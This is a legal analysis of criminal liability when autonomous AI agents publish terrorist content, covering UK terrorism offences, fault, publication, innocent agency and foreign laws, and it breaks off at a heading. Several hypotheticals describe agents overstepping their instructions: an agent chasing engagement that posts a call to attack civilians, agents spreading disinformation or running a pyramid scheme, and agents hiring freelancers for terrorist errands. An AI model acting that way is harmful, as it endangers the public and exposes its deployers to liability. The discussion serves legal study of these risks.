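# Criminal responsibility for extremist material produced by autonomous AI agents

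## How an AI agent can publish terrorist content, and what criminal responsibility requires

Many countries make it a crime to publish certain material about terrorism, such as messages urging people to carry out attacks. Legislators wrote these offences with human publishers in mind, but software can now write and publish such material. An AI agent, meaning a program built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, can run a social media account for weeks without anyone approving its posts. If one of those posts calls for murder, no court can try the software, so either a person or company is held responsible or nobody is.

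English law is the best place to start because a UK official has already gone through the terrorism statutes offence by offence with AI in mind. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is an independent lawyer appointed to report to Parliament on how the UK's terrorism laws work. The barrister Jonathan Hall held the post from 2019 until November 2026, when Rupert Jones took over, according to the reviewer's website. Hall's report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) includes a long annex on generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. The annex lists agents that complete tasks on their own among the subjects it does not consider. Its reasoning mostly concerns chatbots that answer a person's prompt, so applying it to software that posts by itself takes some extra work.

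### From a goal to a post

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in the enormous body of text its developer trained it on. On its own, it only answers. An agent combines the model with software that turns its answers into actions. The software gives the model a goal, and the model drafts a plan and names a first action, such as a news search. The software carries out the search and returns the result, and the model names the next action. This continues until the work is finished or someone stops it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, uses the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks the place, compares hotels, buys the flights and downloads the boarding passes.

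Goals of this kind leave much unspecified. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The model's output then determines whether the agent uses any platform it likes, when it checks with the user, and whether it passes some of the work to other agents, because the instruction does not settle these questions.

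The important change for criminal law is that an AI agent with its own account can publish material no human has seen. Hall regards the legal position as straightforward when a propagandist uses an image generator to make a poster, because the propagandist knows what the poster contains before publishing it.

Several people and companies may help make and run an agent. A developer trains the model and often adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. Another developer may build the agent software around the model. Someone else may modify the model by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by removing the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. A deployer then starts the agent and supplies its instructions, accounts and tools. Lawyers call everyone before the deployer "upstream". One company can fill several of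 these roles, or a different company in a different country can fill each of them, which is why writers speak of a problem of "many hands".

None of these people knows in advance the exact words the agent will publish. Older AI systems followed rules that programmers had written, and the same input gave the same output. A language model's behaviour comes from training, and even its developer often cannot explain why it produced one sentence rather than another. The developer also does not know what each deployer will ask for. The deployer knows the instruction but not what the agent will read while carrying it out, such as the day's news, audience figures and replies from strangers. Those strangers can steer the output. Hall recalls Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and that users set out to corrupt.

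A person may not know what words an AI agent will produce but still have a fairly good idea of the kind of content to expect. Nearly every route to a conviction raises the question of how far a court would accept this general foresight in place of foresight of the exact words.

### Extremist material and terrorist content

Extremist material promotes violent or hateful ideologies, and much of it is lawful in Britain and many other countries. Hall observes that proposals to ban groups for extremism tend to fail because nobody can find a satisfactory legal definition of the word. Terrorist content is a much narrower category, covering only material that a terrorism statute makes it a crime to publish or possess. Broadly, a post has to encourage readers to commit acts of terrorism, or invite support for a proscribed organisation, which is a group the government has banned under terrorism law.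 Making readers sympathetic to terrorist aims is not enough. Pictures of atrocities are common in terrorist propaganda but often fall outside the offences.

Praise for an attack can fall under terrorism law. Hall (2026), in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, explains that glorification does so when the audience could reasonably be expected to infer that they should emulate the attack. So an agent could post hateful commentary for weeks without raising the question of a terrorism offence, although other laws, such as the one against stirring up racial hatred, might apply.

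### What a prosecutor has to prove

Most crimes have a conduct element, what the defendant must have done, and a fault element, the state of mind the defendant must have had when doing it. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella from a café, thinking it is their own, has done what a thief does but without the dishonesty, and so has not committed theft.

The principal is the person who commits the offence. An accessory is guilty of the same offence for helping, encouraging or procuring it, as when someone lends a burglar a ladder knowing what it is for. Being an accessory requires someone else to commit the crime, so the term is awkward to apply when a program carries out the act.

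Some offences also require a result, and the prosecution must then show that the defendant caused it. A driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist has caused the cyclist's injury, because the cyclist would not have been hurt but for the glance, and such an injury is a foreseeable consequence of not watching the road. If the driver only bruises the cyclist's arm, and lightning then kills the cyclist on the walk home, the driver did not cause the death in law, because an unconnected event broke the chain of causation. The Law Commission thinks defendants might similarly argue that an AI's unpredicted output was an intervening cause. But at least in the civil law of negligence, a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would come about. If a household robot injures a baby, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by pointing out that nobody can explain why it did so, because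 it was foreseeable that a machine moving around a home might hurt a child.

Fault comes in degrees, one of which is intention. A person intends what they set out to bring about, and English law can extend this to what they foresee as virtually certain. A burglar who smashes a window to get at a laptop intends to smash it, even if they would have preferred to find it open. Hall notes that the extension could reach the maker of a general-purpose model, who may be virtually certain that someone among millions of users will generate terrorist content with it. The same may be true of the maker of a word processor.

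Knowledge means being aware that something is the case. A witness who swears they were at home one evening commits perjury if they remember being in the pub, but not if they have misremembered. Recklessness means being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, for example by lighting a bonfire beside a neighbour's fence and carrying on despite thinking the fence might catch fire.

Negligence is conduct that falls short of what a reasonably careful person would do, whether or not the person was aware of the risk. A driver who drifts into a parked car while tuning the radio has driven carelessly, even if the driver never thought of the danger. Under strict liability, the prosecution does not have to prove fault for some or all of the conduct, so a motorist who exceeds the speed limit is guilty even if the speedometer was broken.

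The most important distinction for agents is between recklessness and negligence. According to Hall, the offence of encouraging terrorism by glorifying it requires at least subjective recklessness, meaning the defendant was personally aware of the risk. A deployer who should have thought of the danger but didn't is negligent and has not committed that offence.

The Law Commission uses an example from financial law to show how hard criminal responsibility can be to prove. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products bring in more money, and it sends them with no employee checking. Misleading investors knowingly or recklessly is a crime, but the company knew only that messages were going out, not about any particular one. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would have to show that the company was aware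 the system might send false statements and that it was unreasonable to run that risk. Much would depend on how the company had tested and set up the system. If the prosecution can prove neither knowledge nor recklessness, nobody is guilty, although investors lost money to false statements. Prosecutors would face much the same difficulty if the system were posting to the followers of a social media page.

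### Why the software cannot stand trial

A defendant must be a legal person. Human beings qualify, and so do companies, which can own property, sue and be prosecuted in their own names. An AI system is not a legal person. Krook (2026) adds in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on agents that hire people to carry out crimes, that the law does not regard software as able to act or to have a guilty mind. Companies have no minds either, so courts attribute to a company the state of mind of someone who works for it. They cannot do this for an AI agent, because no human being is part of it. Hall writes that "the computer is not in the dock" and compares generative AI to a "wicked child", able to do harm but too young for criminal responsibility.

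Hall reasons that because a chatbot cannot commit an offence, a human cannot conspire with it or encourage it to commit one. On his reasoning, that rules out two common ways of holding a person in the background criminally responsible.

Parliament could change this by granting AI systems some form of legal personality. The Law Commission raises the possibility but calls it potentially radical and doubts that the systems of 2025 were advanced enough to justify it. Krook rejects prosecuting agents themselves as impractical.

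### The responsibility gap

Matthias described the philosophical version of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starting from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode and you could not have guarded against it. A machine that learns fits neither case, because its operator did not choose what it did and its maker could not have predicted it. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible, and called this the responsibility gap. Matthias thought software agents made the problem worse because they act out of their creator's sight, and the creator may hear about a fault only long afterwards.

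Krook applies the argument to present-day agents with the example of a user who says "make me lots of money" and finds that the agent has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent cannot be guilty of anything. This reasoning holds only for a user who never suspected the agent might break the law, since many crimes can be committed recklessly.

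Matthias's argument also fits today's agents imperfectly. It was mainly about machines that keep rewriting themselves as they work, whereas developers usually fix a language model's settings before release, and afterwards mostly its input varies. A deployer who cannot predict an agent can generally still switch it off. This is also a kind of control, and it matters more once the deployer learns that something is wrong.

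Even a real gap in criminal responsibility may be acceptable. As the Law Commission points out, plenty of harm happens for which nobody is criminally liable, and the question is whether the purposes of criminal law require someone to be held liable in the particular case. There is also a danger that the law will blame whoever was closest to the harm. *Operational Agency*, a 2026 paper on tracing blame through AI systems, notes that after the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the human safety driver instead.

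### A page about a war

Suppose a person, the deployer, runs a social media page about a war and gives an AI agent the login and a single instruction to enlarge the page's audience. The agent runs on one company's general-purpose model inside another company's agent software, and nobody has modified either. For five days it posts maps and news summaries and tracks how each post does. The angrier posts do better, so it writes more of them. On the sixth day it publishes a message that praises a recent attack on civilians and urges followers to do the same where they live. Nobody asked for the message or read it before it was published.

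The story is invented but plausible. Krook cites an IBM warning about an agent that is told to boost a social media account, finds that disinformation draws views, and posts a lot of it. The message in the example is worse than disinformation. It calls for imitation as well as offering praise, so we can assume that it is terrorist content.

Four moments matter. The deployer launches the agent on day one, and the agent publishes its first worrying post on day six. On day seven a reader warns the deployer by sending a copy of the post, which the deployer reads. The deployer then leaves the agent running with the same instruction, and on day nine it publishes a second message much like the first.

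The dates matter because fault must exist at the time of the conduct. A courier who learns on Friday that Monday's parcel contained cocaine did not knowingly carry cocaine on Monday. The deployer clearly acts by launching the agent on day one, but may know very little then about what will follow. After the warning on day seven, the deployer knows a good deal but does almost nothing except leave the program running. The law does not readily let a prosecutor combine the act of day one with the knowledge of day seven.

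The deployer's state of mind at launch can also vary. The deployer may have wanted posts of this kind and kept the instruction bland to have an excuse to give the police. Or the deployer may not have wanted them but suspected that an agent seeking an audience on that subject might publish them, and launched it anyway without setting any limits. Or the possibility may never have occurred to the deployer, who thought of the agent as a marketing tool.

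Because all three deployers type the same words and the agent publishes the same message, a prosecutor would have to tell them apart by other evidence, such as private messages or the deployer's earlier conversations with AI systems, which Krook expects courts to use. The warning makes the greatest difference to the deployer who had never thought of the danger, because from day seven that deployer can no longer claim to be unaware of it.

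## What the laws on terrorist content forbid

To prosecute the deployer of the war page, the Crown would have to choose an offence and prove every part of it. UK law has six main candidates, some of which fit a post by an AI agent far better than others. The *Terrorism Act 2006* contains the offences of encouraging terrorism and disseminating terrorist publications. The *Terrorism Act 2000* contains three offences about support for proscribed organisations and one about information that would help a terrorist.

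All six rest, directly or indirectly, on the 2000 Act's broad definition of terrorism, which includes using or threatening serious violence, anywhere in the world, to influence a government or intimidate the public for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. This definition can cover attacks in a war. In *R v Gul* (2013), the defendant had posted videos of attacks by al-Qaeda and the Taliban, with commentary encouraging others to copy them. The issue was whether attacks on armed forces in a civil war or insurgency count as terrorism, and the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the appeal, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013). So an agent that urges readers to copy a militia's ambush of an army convoy may be producing terrorist content, even if the ambush hurt no civilians.

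### Encouraging terrorism

Section 1 of the 2006 Act makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person is likely to understand as encouraging members of its audience to commit, prepare or instigate acts of terrorism. The encouragement can be indirect, which can include glorifying terrorism. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives the example of circulating a picture of the man who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calling him a hero. Sounds and images count as statements. The audience must be members of the public, in Britain or abroad, which includes a group that anyone can join by paying a fee.

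Since 2019, the test has been how a reasonable person would be likely to understand the statement. Before then, it was how some of the actual readers were likely to understand it. The change helps the deployer a little, because an agent that optimizes for engagement may attract followers who see a call to arms in almost anything. A court must still consider the whole statement and the circumstances in which it appeared. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was actually encouraged.

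When publishing the statement or causing someone else to publish it, the defendant must intend it to encourage terrorism or be reckless about whether it will. The maximum sentence is 15 years. In England and Wales, the Director of Public Prosecutions must consent to a prosecution, and needs the Attorney General's permission to do so if the offence appears to be connected with another country's affairs. A prosecution over a page about a foreign war could well need that permission.

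The message on day six easily meets the content test, because it tells followers to attack civilians where they live. The deployer who wanted such posts has the necessary intention. In the other two versions, the deployer's liability depends on recklessness, and the deployer may also have a defence.

If the prosecution cannot prove intention, defendants can escape conviction by showing that the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and that this was clear in all the circumstances. A broadcaster that plays a clip of a terrorist's speech in a news report is an obvious example. The deployer could perhaps show that the message was not the deployer's view, but showing that this was clear to readers is much harder because the message appeared under the page's name. A label explaining that software writes the posts might help, although readers could still assume that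 the owner agrees with them. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation knows of no reported case in which the defence has arisen.

A person can lose this defence after the police serve a notice requiring them to remove or change a statement. If they fail to comply within two working days, without a reasonable excuse, they count as having endorsed it. If they comply but later publish something to the same effect, they also count as endorsing the new statement, unless they took every reasonable step to prevent it, to check for it, and to remove it once they knew about it.

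Parliament wrote this rule long before AI agents existed, but it fits them well. Suppose the warning on day seven had been a police notice, and the deployer had deleted the first message but left the agent running. When the agent published its second message on day nine, the deployer could have relied on the defence only if they had made a serious effort to stop a repeat. The police have never used the power, which Hall calls a "hollow measure".

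### Disseminating terrorist publications

Section 2 of the 2006 Act covers distributing, selling or lending a terrorist publication, transmitting its contents electronically, providing a service that enables others to read it, and possessing it in order to do any of these things. A publication qualifies if a reasonable person is likely to understand it as encouraging terrorism. It also qualifies if it is likely to be useful to terrorists and some recipients are likely to understand that as its main purpose.

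The defendant must intend to encourage or assist terrorism, or be reckless about doing so. The defence for views that are not the defendant's own applies to material that encourages terrorism, but not to a bomb-making manual. The maximum sentence is again 15 years. Unlike the section 1 offence, this one does not require a public audience, so sending a video to one friend can be enough.

An agent told to enlarge an audience might commit the conduct element without writing anything, by resharing whatever is popular. Prosecutors often deal with people who share existing propaganda. In September 2026 a court jailed a 24-year-old man from Kent for eight years for offences that included sharing videos of beheadings by Islamic State (Daesh) (Counter Terrorism Policing, *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos*, 2026). The jury had convicted him of two counts of disseminating a terrorist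 publication and two of expressing support for a proscribed organisation.

*R v Faraz* (2012) limits the evidence prosecutors can use. The defendant had sold books and videos through an Islamic bookshop in Birmingham, and the prosecution told the jury that people involved in terrorism had owned some of the same titles. The Court of Appeal quashed the dissemination convictions because owning a book does not show that the book encouraged its owner, and the evidence was highly prejudicial. A prosecutor would face the same objection if an attacker turned out to have followed the war page, since that alone would prove little about what the agent's posts meant to a reasonable reader.

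### Supporting a proscribed organisation

If the message on day six had also praised the banned group behind the attack, sections 12 and 13 of the 2000 Act would be relevant.

Section 12(1) makes it an offence to invite support for a proscribed organisation. Support can mean approval as well as practical help, but the defendant must know that they are inviting it. In 2016 the Court of Appeal made clear in *R v Choudary* that expressing a belief in the group's favour was not enough. The government thought this did not cover speakers who inspired support without asking for it, so Parliament added section 12(1A) in 2019. A person commits this offence by expressing an opinion or belief that supports a proscribed organisation, if they are reckless about whether their words will encourage anyone they are directed to to back the group. The maximum sentence for either offence is 14 years in prison.

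The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v ABJ; R v BDN* (2026) suggests that section 12(1A) fits a careless deployer less well than it first appears to. Prosecutors had charged two people over public statements made in the days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. One gave a speech in Brighton calling the attack a victory, and the other stood outside Downing Street with a placard about Hamas. Before their trials, the defendants argued that the offence was incompatible with freedom of expression. The court disagreed and, according to its *Press Summary of R v ABJ; R v BDN* (2026), also held that juries need not weigh free speech separately in each case.

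To reach that result, the judges identified two states of mind that the prosecution must prove. The defendant must have known that the opinion they expressed was supportive of the organisation. They must also have been aware of a risk that the audience would be encouraged to support the organisation, and it must have been unreasonable to take that risk. Recklessness is therefore enough for the effect of the words but not for their meaning. A speaker who does not realise that listeners will take a phrase as a reference to Hamas is not guilty, even if that is the natural way to understand it.

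A deployer who has not read a post does not know what it supports, so on the court's reasoning section 12(1A) would not apply to the deployer on day six, however reckless it was to launch the agent. The deployer also had not read the second message when the agent published it on day nine, although a court might be less sympathetic to someone who deliberately avoided looking.

Under the same judgment, words are "directed" only to people whom the speaker intends to reach. Someone who posts on a public social media site directs the post to anyone who reads it there, but the Brighton speaker had not directed her words to people who watched a recording that the *Daily Mail* put online. The deployer wants as many people as possible to read the page, so the prosecution would have little trouble proving that the page was directed to its readers, but it would have difficulty showing that the deployer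 had expressed anything.

Section 13 is the closest of the six to strict liability. It is an offence to wear, carry or display an article in a public place in a way that arouses reasonable suspicion that the person is a member or supporter of a proscribed organisation. Since 2019 it has also been an offence to publish an image of such an article in a way that arouses the same suspicion. The image may be "produced by any means", which must include an AI image generator. The maximum prison sentence is six months.

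The main case is *Pwr v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022). Three men who had carried flags of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) at a demonstration in London argued that the prosecution should have to prove a guilty state of mind. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court dismisses protestors' appeal over PKK flag conviction* (2022), the court held that section 13(1) creates a strict liability offence and that its restriction on free expression is proportionate. The prosecution therefore did not have to show that the men knew what the flags stood for.

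In *Pwr*, the prosecution did have to show that the defendants knew they were carrying flags. The judges said that a person would not be guilty if someone stuck a flag into their backpack without their knowledge. A deployer whose agent posted a picture of a militant group's banner might claim to be in the same position. But the deployer knew that the agent would publish something, and is more like a marcher who agrees to carry whatever flag a machine hands over without looking at it. *Pwr* concerned physical flags and does not settle which comparison a court would prefer for images online.

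### Collecting information useful to a terrorist

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect or record information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, to possess a document that contains it, or to view such a document online, even if nothing is published. The maximum sentence is 15 years. An agent doing research for the war page could download a weapons manual to the deployer's cloud storage, and the deployer might then possess it.

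The section does not mention a fault element, but in 2009 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *R v G* that the defendant must know that they have the document and what kind of information is in it. Defendants also have a defence if they had a reasonable excuse. Parliament has made clear that this includes not knowing, and having no reason to believe, that the document contained such information. Journalism and academic research are also reasonable excuses. A deployer who never opened the folder should be safe unless the agent had sent them a summary of what it found.

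### Who publishes an agent's post

For the offences in sections 1 and 2, a human being or company must have published or distributed the material, but recklessness about its effect is enough. The agent cannot commit these offences because it is not a legal person. The possible defendants are therefore the deployer, the social media company that carries the post, and the developers.

In section 1, "publishing" a statement covers publishing it to the public in any manner, providing an electronic service through which the public has access to it, and using someone else's electronic service to enable or help the public to see it. Macdonald (2017), in *The Terrorism Act 2006*, reads the definition as wide enough to include internet service providers and website administrators.

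The deployer's conduct fits the third kind of publishing best, because the deployer opened an account with a social media company and connected an agent to it so that the public would read the agent's posts. The defence would reply that the definition concerns access to a particular statement, and that this statement did not exist on day one, when the deployer last did anything. It would add, following the Supreme Court in *R v ABJ*, that courts presume an offence requires the defendant to do the forbidden act knowingly unless Parliament has clearly provided otherwise.

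The prosecution has the better argument on the meaning of "publish". People routinely schedule posts, and a person who schedules a message for next week publishes it next week. If the deployer is not the publisher of posts on the deployer's own page, the only other candidate is the social media company, which knew even less about them. A court could accept that the deployer published the message and treat the deployer's ignorance as a question of fault. The comparison with scheduling does not fully resolve the issue, because the author of a scheduled message has read it, and there seems to be no UK decision on a post that nobody had read.

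Section 1 also applies to someone who "causes another to publish" a statement. "Another" naturally means another person, so the phrase may not cover causing an AI agent to publish. A prosecutor could avoid the problem by arguing that the other person is the social media company, which is a legal person and arguably a publisher, since it provides the service through which the public sees the post. On that argument, the deployer caused the company to publish the message, and the agent was only the means. Publishing alone would not make the company guilty, since the prosecution would also have to prove its intention or recklessness.

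Hall thinks developers and others upstream are not publishers of what a generative AI system produces. The wording of the definition mostly supports this, because followers of the war page gain access to the message through the social media site, and the model's developer supplied only the means of writing it. The obstacle to prosecuting the developer is that it has not done what the offence forbids. Its nationality would not protect it, because section 17 of the 2006 Act extends the encouragement offence to acts anywhere in the world, by people and companies of any nationality.

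Hall's view is less convincing when one company builds the model, writes its instructions, runs the software and provides the service on which the public reads the result. A social network might do this by giving its own model an account that replies to users in public. The company would then seem to be publishing the replies, although the prosecution would still have to prove fault.

The definition of publishing may also cover the time after a statement is first posted. The agent's first message was still on the page on day seven, when the deployer read it. If providing or using a service to give the public access to a statement continues for as long as the statement is available, the deployer may still have been publishing the message on day seven, now with full knowledge of its contents. The notice procedure supports this reading, because it treats someone who leaves a statement online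 as endorsing it. Whether simply leaving an agent running can be a crime is a separate and harder question.

### A conversation with one person

Hall also thinks that a private conversation between one person and a chatbot does not count as publication. Section 1 requires an audience drawn from the public, and one user reading replies is not such an audience. Hall calls radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult problem that generative AI raises for terrorism law. A chatbot could spend months persuading a lonely user that murder is justified without anyone committing the offence of encouraging terrorism. A user who posts the conversation online is its publisher.

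A person can commit some of the other offences without a public audience, for example by inviting support for a banned group in a private message or disseminating a terrorist publication to a single recipient. Section 2 also covers providing a service that enables others to read a terrorist publication. On its natural reading, this does not cover a chatbot company, because the publication must already exist and a chatbot composes its reply on request. The company would also need to intend the encouragement or be reckless about it. The user is at greater risk, since someone who asks for and saves instructions for making a bomb may be guilty under section 58 even if nobody has published anything.

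An AI agent can make it hard to tell private communication from public. If the agent on the war page sent the same appeal to a thousand followers in separate private messages, each would see a one-to-one conversation. But a court could decide that the deployer had addressed a section of the public, because the messages share a text and a purpose. The case for treating the messages as public would be weaker if the agent wrote something different to each follower, though the danger might be greater.

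### The 2026 review of encouragement

In 2026, Hall began an independent review of section 1 that the UK government had commissioned. The *Terms of Reference* (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026) include how the offence has worked online, how it "can and should operate" there, why some arrests do not lead to prosecution, and whether Parliament should change the law. They do not mention AI, but the question about the online environment could cover it.

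The review has no published result so far. In early December 2026 the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's website still carried the call for evidence, under the heading *Independent Review of Section 1 Terrorism Act 2006*. Hall has since left the post, so Rupert Jones may have to finish the work. The review would be a good place to settle who counts as the publisher of an agent's post, and whether the defence for other people's views should also cover a machine's.

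### Other countries' offences

Other countries also punish public encouragement of terrorism, but their laws require different states of mind. The table compares the main offences with section 1.

| Law | What it forbids | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Terrorism Act 2006, section 1 | Publishing a statement that encourages terrorism, including by glorifying it | Intention to encourage, or recklessness about it | 15 years |
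| EU: Directive 2017/541, article 5 | Distributing a message to the public that advocates terrorist offences and causes a danger that someone may commit one | Intention to incite | Set by each country |
| Germany: Criminal Code, section 140 | Publicly approving of certain serious crimes in a way likely to disturb the public peace | Intention, which includes accepting a possibility one has foreseen | 3 years |
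| France: Penal Code, article 421-2-5 | Directly provoking terrorist acts, or publicly defending them | Intention | 5 years, or 7 if online |
| Australia: Criminal Code, section 80.2C | Advocating terrorism, including some forms of praise | Recklessness about whether someone will commit terrorism as a result | 7 years |
| Australia: Criminal Code, section 474.45B | Using the internet to access, share or publish violent extremist material | Intentional conduct, with recklessness about the nature of the material | 5 years |
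| Canada: Criminal Code, section 83.221 | Counselling others to commit terrorism offences without specifying which | Deliberate counselling, with intention or awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk that someone will commit the offence | 5 years |

The EU directive sets a minimum, and member states may go further. A country that only met the minimum could convict a deployer who wanted violent posts but not one who merely suspected that they might appear. Under German law, a person acts intentionally if they see that a result is possible and accept it, so a German court might convict a deployer who foresaw that such posts might appear and accepted them. A deployer who foresaw the possibility but seriously trusted that no such posts would appear would lack intention.

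Australia's offence about violent extremist material is the most interesting for AI agents because the defendant need only be aware of a substantial risk that the material is of the forbidden kind and take that risk without justification. The UK's section 12(1A), by contrast, requires the defendant to know what the words support. The Australian test fits a deployer who has not read the posts but has a good idea of what they may contain. The prosecution would still have to show that the deployer, and not just the software, intentionally transmitted or published something.

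Australia changed its laws again in January 2026, after two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach the month before. Parliament created a power to ban "prohibited hate groups" and increased penalties for religious leaders who advocate violence. These measures mainly target organisations and preachers, and do not settle who is responsible when software writes extremist material.

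French law comes closest to answering that question. It applies media law's rules on who is responsible for a publication to terrorist provocation online. The director of the publication is the principal offender if the message was fixed before publication, as a written article is. Failing that, responsibility passes to the author, and then to the producer of the service. A prosecutor can therefore start from a person's position without having to establish who composed the words.

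French courts have applied these rules to an ordinary social media page. Julien Sanchez, a politician, left up hateful comments about Muslims that other people had posted on his public Facebook wall. The courts fined him as the producer of the page, and in *Sanchez v France* (2023) the European Court of Human Rights found that this did not breach his freedom of expression. The offence was incitement to hatred, and humans wrote the comments. But Sanchez, like the deployer after day seven, controlled a page where someone else's words were appearing, and the courts expected him to deal with them.

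## Innocent agency: treating the AI agent as the deployer's instrument

French courts can hold the producer of a page responsible for other people's words. An English prosecutor has no such rule for the war page and must show that the deployer, in law, published it. The old doctrine of innocent agency may help. Under it, the law treats someone who uses an innocent person to carry out a crime as having done the act themselves.

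### How the doctrine works

In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby to die gave the baby's nurse a bottle of poison, called it medicine and asked her to give the child a dose. The nurse did not, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the bottle and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder. *Innocent agency*, part of the Australian Attorney-General's Department's guide to the federal criminal code, explains that the law imputes the boy's act to the mother, who already had the intention that murder requires.

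Courts needed the doctrine because an accessory was guilty only if somebody else had committed the crime. A five-year-old cannot commit murder, so the mother could not have been convicted as an accessory. As Williams (1992) points out in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, the doctrine makes her the killer rather than an accessory to what the child did.

English courts use a definition that a Law Commission working party wrote in 1972 and the Court of Appeal approved in *R v Stringer* (1992). The user must intentionally cause another person to carry out all or part of the conduct element. That person must be innocent, either because they lack the fault element, like a courier who thinks a parcel of drugs contains books, or because they lack capacity, like a small child. The law then treats the user as a principal and attributes the innocent person's act to them, but not any state of mind. The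 user is guilty if they personally have whatever fault the offence requires. If the mother had believed that the bottle contained medicine, the boy would still have killed the baby, but she would not have been guilty of murder.

An innocent agent can be far more complicated than a child. In *R v Varley & Ors* (2019), the Serious Fraud Office accused four former senior Barclays executives of conspiring to put false statements into documents that the bank issued while raising money in 2008. The trial judge refused to attribute the men's alleged dishonesty to the bank and dismissed the charges against it, and a second judge in effect upheld that ruling. The trial judge then ruled that the men could not be guilty either, because only the bank could make statements in its own documents. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that they could in principle have committed the offence through the bank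 as their innocent agent. A jury would have to decide whether the bank, which had a board and its own way of making decisions, had been their instrument.

The same judgment limits the doctrine to cases where it is plausible to say that the defendant did the forbidden act. This excludes offences that only a certain kind of person can commit, and offences that imply personal conduct, such as bigamy. *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976) strained this limit. Leak forced his wife to have sex with Cogan, who believed that she consented. The Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction for rape but upheld Leak's, although a husband could not then in law rape his own wife, so Leak could not have committed the crime directly. Lanham's *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* (1980) identifies three different grounds for the decision: causation, innocent agency and aiding the crime. Australia's code implicitly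 rejects the result, because its test is whether the conduct would have been an offence if the person behind it had engaged in it.

Publishing easily passes this test. People have long published through printers and newsagents, and anyone can commit the offence in section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006*. Section 12(1A) of the *Terrorism Act 2000*, which punishes expressing an opinion that supports a proscribed organisation, may not pass. A court might decide that a person cannot express an opinion by proxy, especially an opinion they have never seen.

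### Whether software is an agent or a tool

AI agents got their name from computer science, and it does not make them agents in law. The word is confusing in criminal law even when no software is involved. In the High Court of Australia's *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004), two of the judges wrote that calling the go-between an "agent" served only to confuse, because in private law an agent is someone with authority to create legal relations on another's behalf. They preferred "innocent instrument". They quoted an English treatise of 1803, in which a person who arranges a death is the principal, whether by leaving poison in the victim's food or by sending an insane person to kill.

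Modern definitions of innocent agency cover only people. The English definition refers to "a person who is himself innocent", and Australia's code refers to the "conduct of another person". Software is not a person, so it cannot be an innocent agent under these definitions. The deployer can still be liable, because prosecutors need no special doctrine to convict someone who uses a tool. Setting a timer is the bomber's own act, and a pamphleteer who uses a printing press is still a publisher. If the AI agent is a tool, the deployer published the message directly.

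The label does affect what the defence can argue. If the go-between is human, the defence can say that they made their own decision. In *Regina v Shuck* (1992), a company officer's instructions led an innocent third party to divert large sums of the company's money. The issue was whether the third party had exercised independent judgment or, in the trial judge's words to the jury, "who was calling the shots". That issue does not arise with a timer. An AI agent that picks its own topics, wording and posting times looks at first much more like the third party than like the timer.

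*Operational Agency* builds on this resemblance. It argues that modern AI is neither a simple tool nor a person, and that a general instruction to a system that makes its own decisions obscures the causal link between the user and the result. In its example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the system sends out subordinate agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The argument is strongest in copyright, where American courts look for a volitional act of copying. Criminal courts have more experience with instruments that behave unpredictably. A man who orders his dog to attack a neighbour is responsible for the bite, even though he did not choose where the dog would bite. A court would probably give more weight to what the deployer sent the agent to do than to how many small decisions it made on the way.

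The defence could draw a weak argument from the *Fraud Act 2006*, under which a false statement can count as made when someone submits it to a device designed to receive or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. The *Terrorism Act 2006* has no similar provision for statements that a machine composes and sends out, so a defence lawyer could argue that Parliament mentions machines when it wants to include them. But express words were useful in a law on fraud because it is natural to doubt whether anyone can lie to a machine, whereas publishing has depended on machines since the invention of printing.

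American and German law avoid the problem through their wording. Under 18 U.S.C. section 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is punishable as a principal if the act would be a federal crime had that person, or someone else, performed it directly. The subsection does not specify who or what must do the act, so a prosecutor could apply it to software without deciding whether software can be an agent. The word "willfully" still requires a guilty mind. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who commits an offence personally or through another. German lawyers take "another" to mean a human being, so a person who uses a machine or an animal commits the offence personally. A German deployer who wanted the posts would therefore be the direct perpetrator.

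Innocent agency applies in its ordinary form when software recruits people. Krook describes an AI agent that hires freelancers online and splits a terrorist plot into errands that look harmless on their own, such as buying a backpack or renting storage space. If the AI agent on the war page paid a freelancer to put up posters of the day-six message in a language the freelancer could not read, the freelancer would be an innocent agent, and a deployer who wanted such messages would be the principal. A freelancer who understood the posters and put them up anyway would be the principal, and the deployer could at most be an accessory.

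### Hallevy's three models

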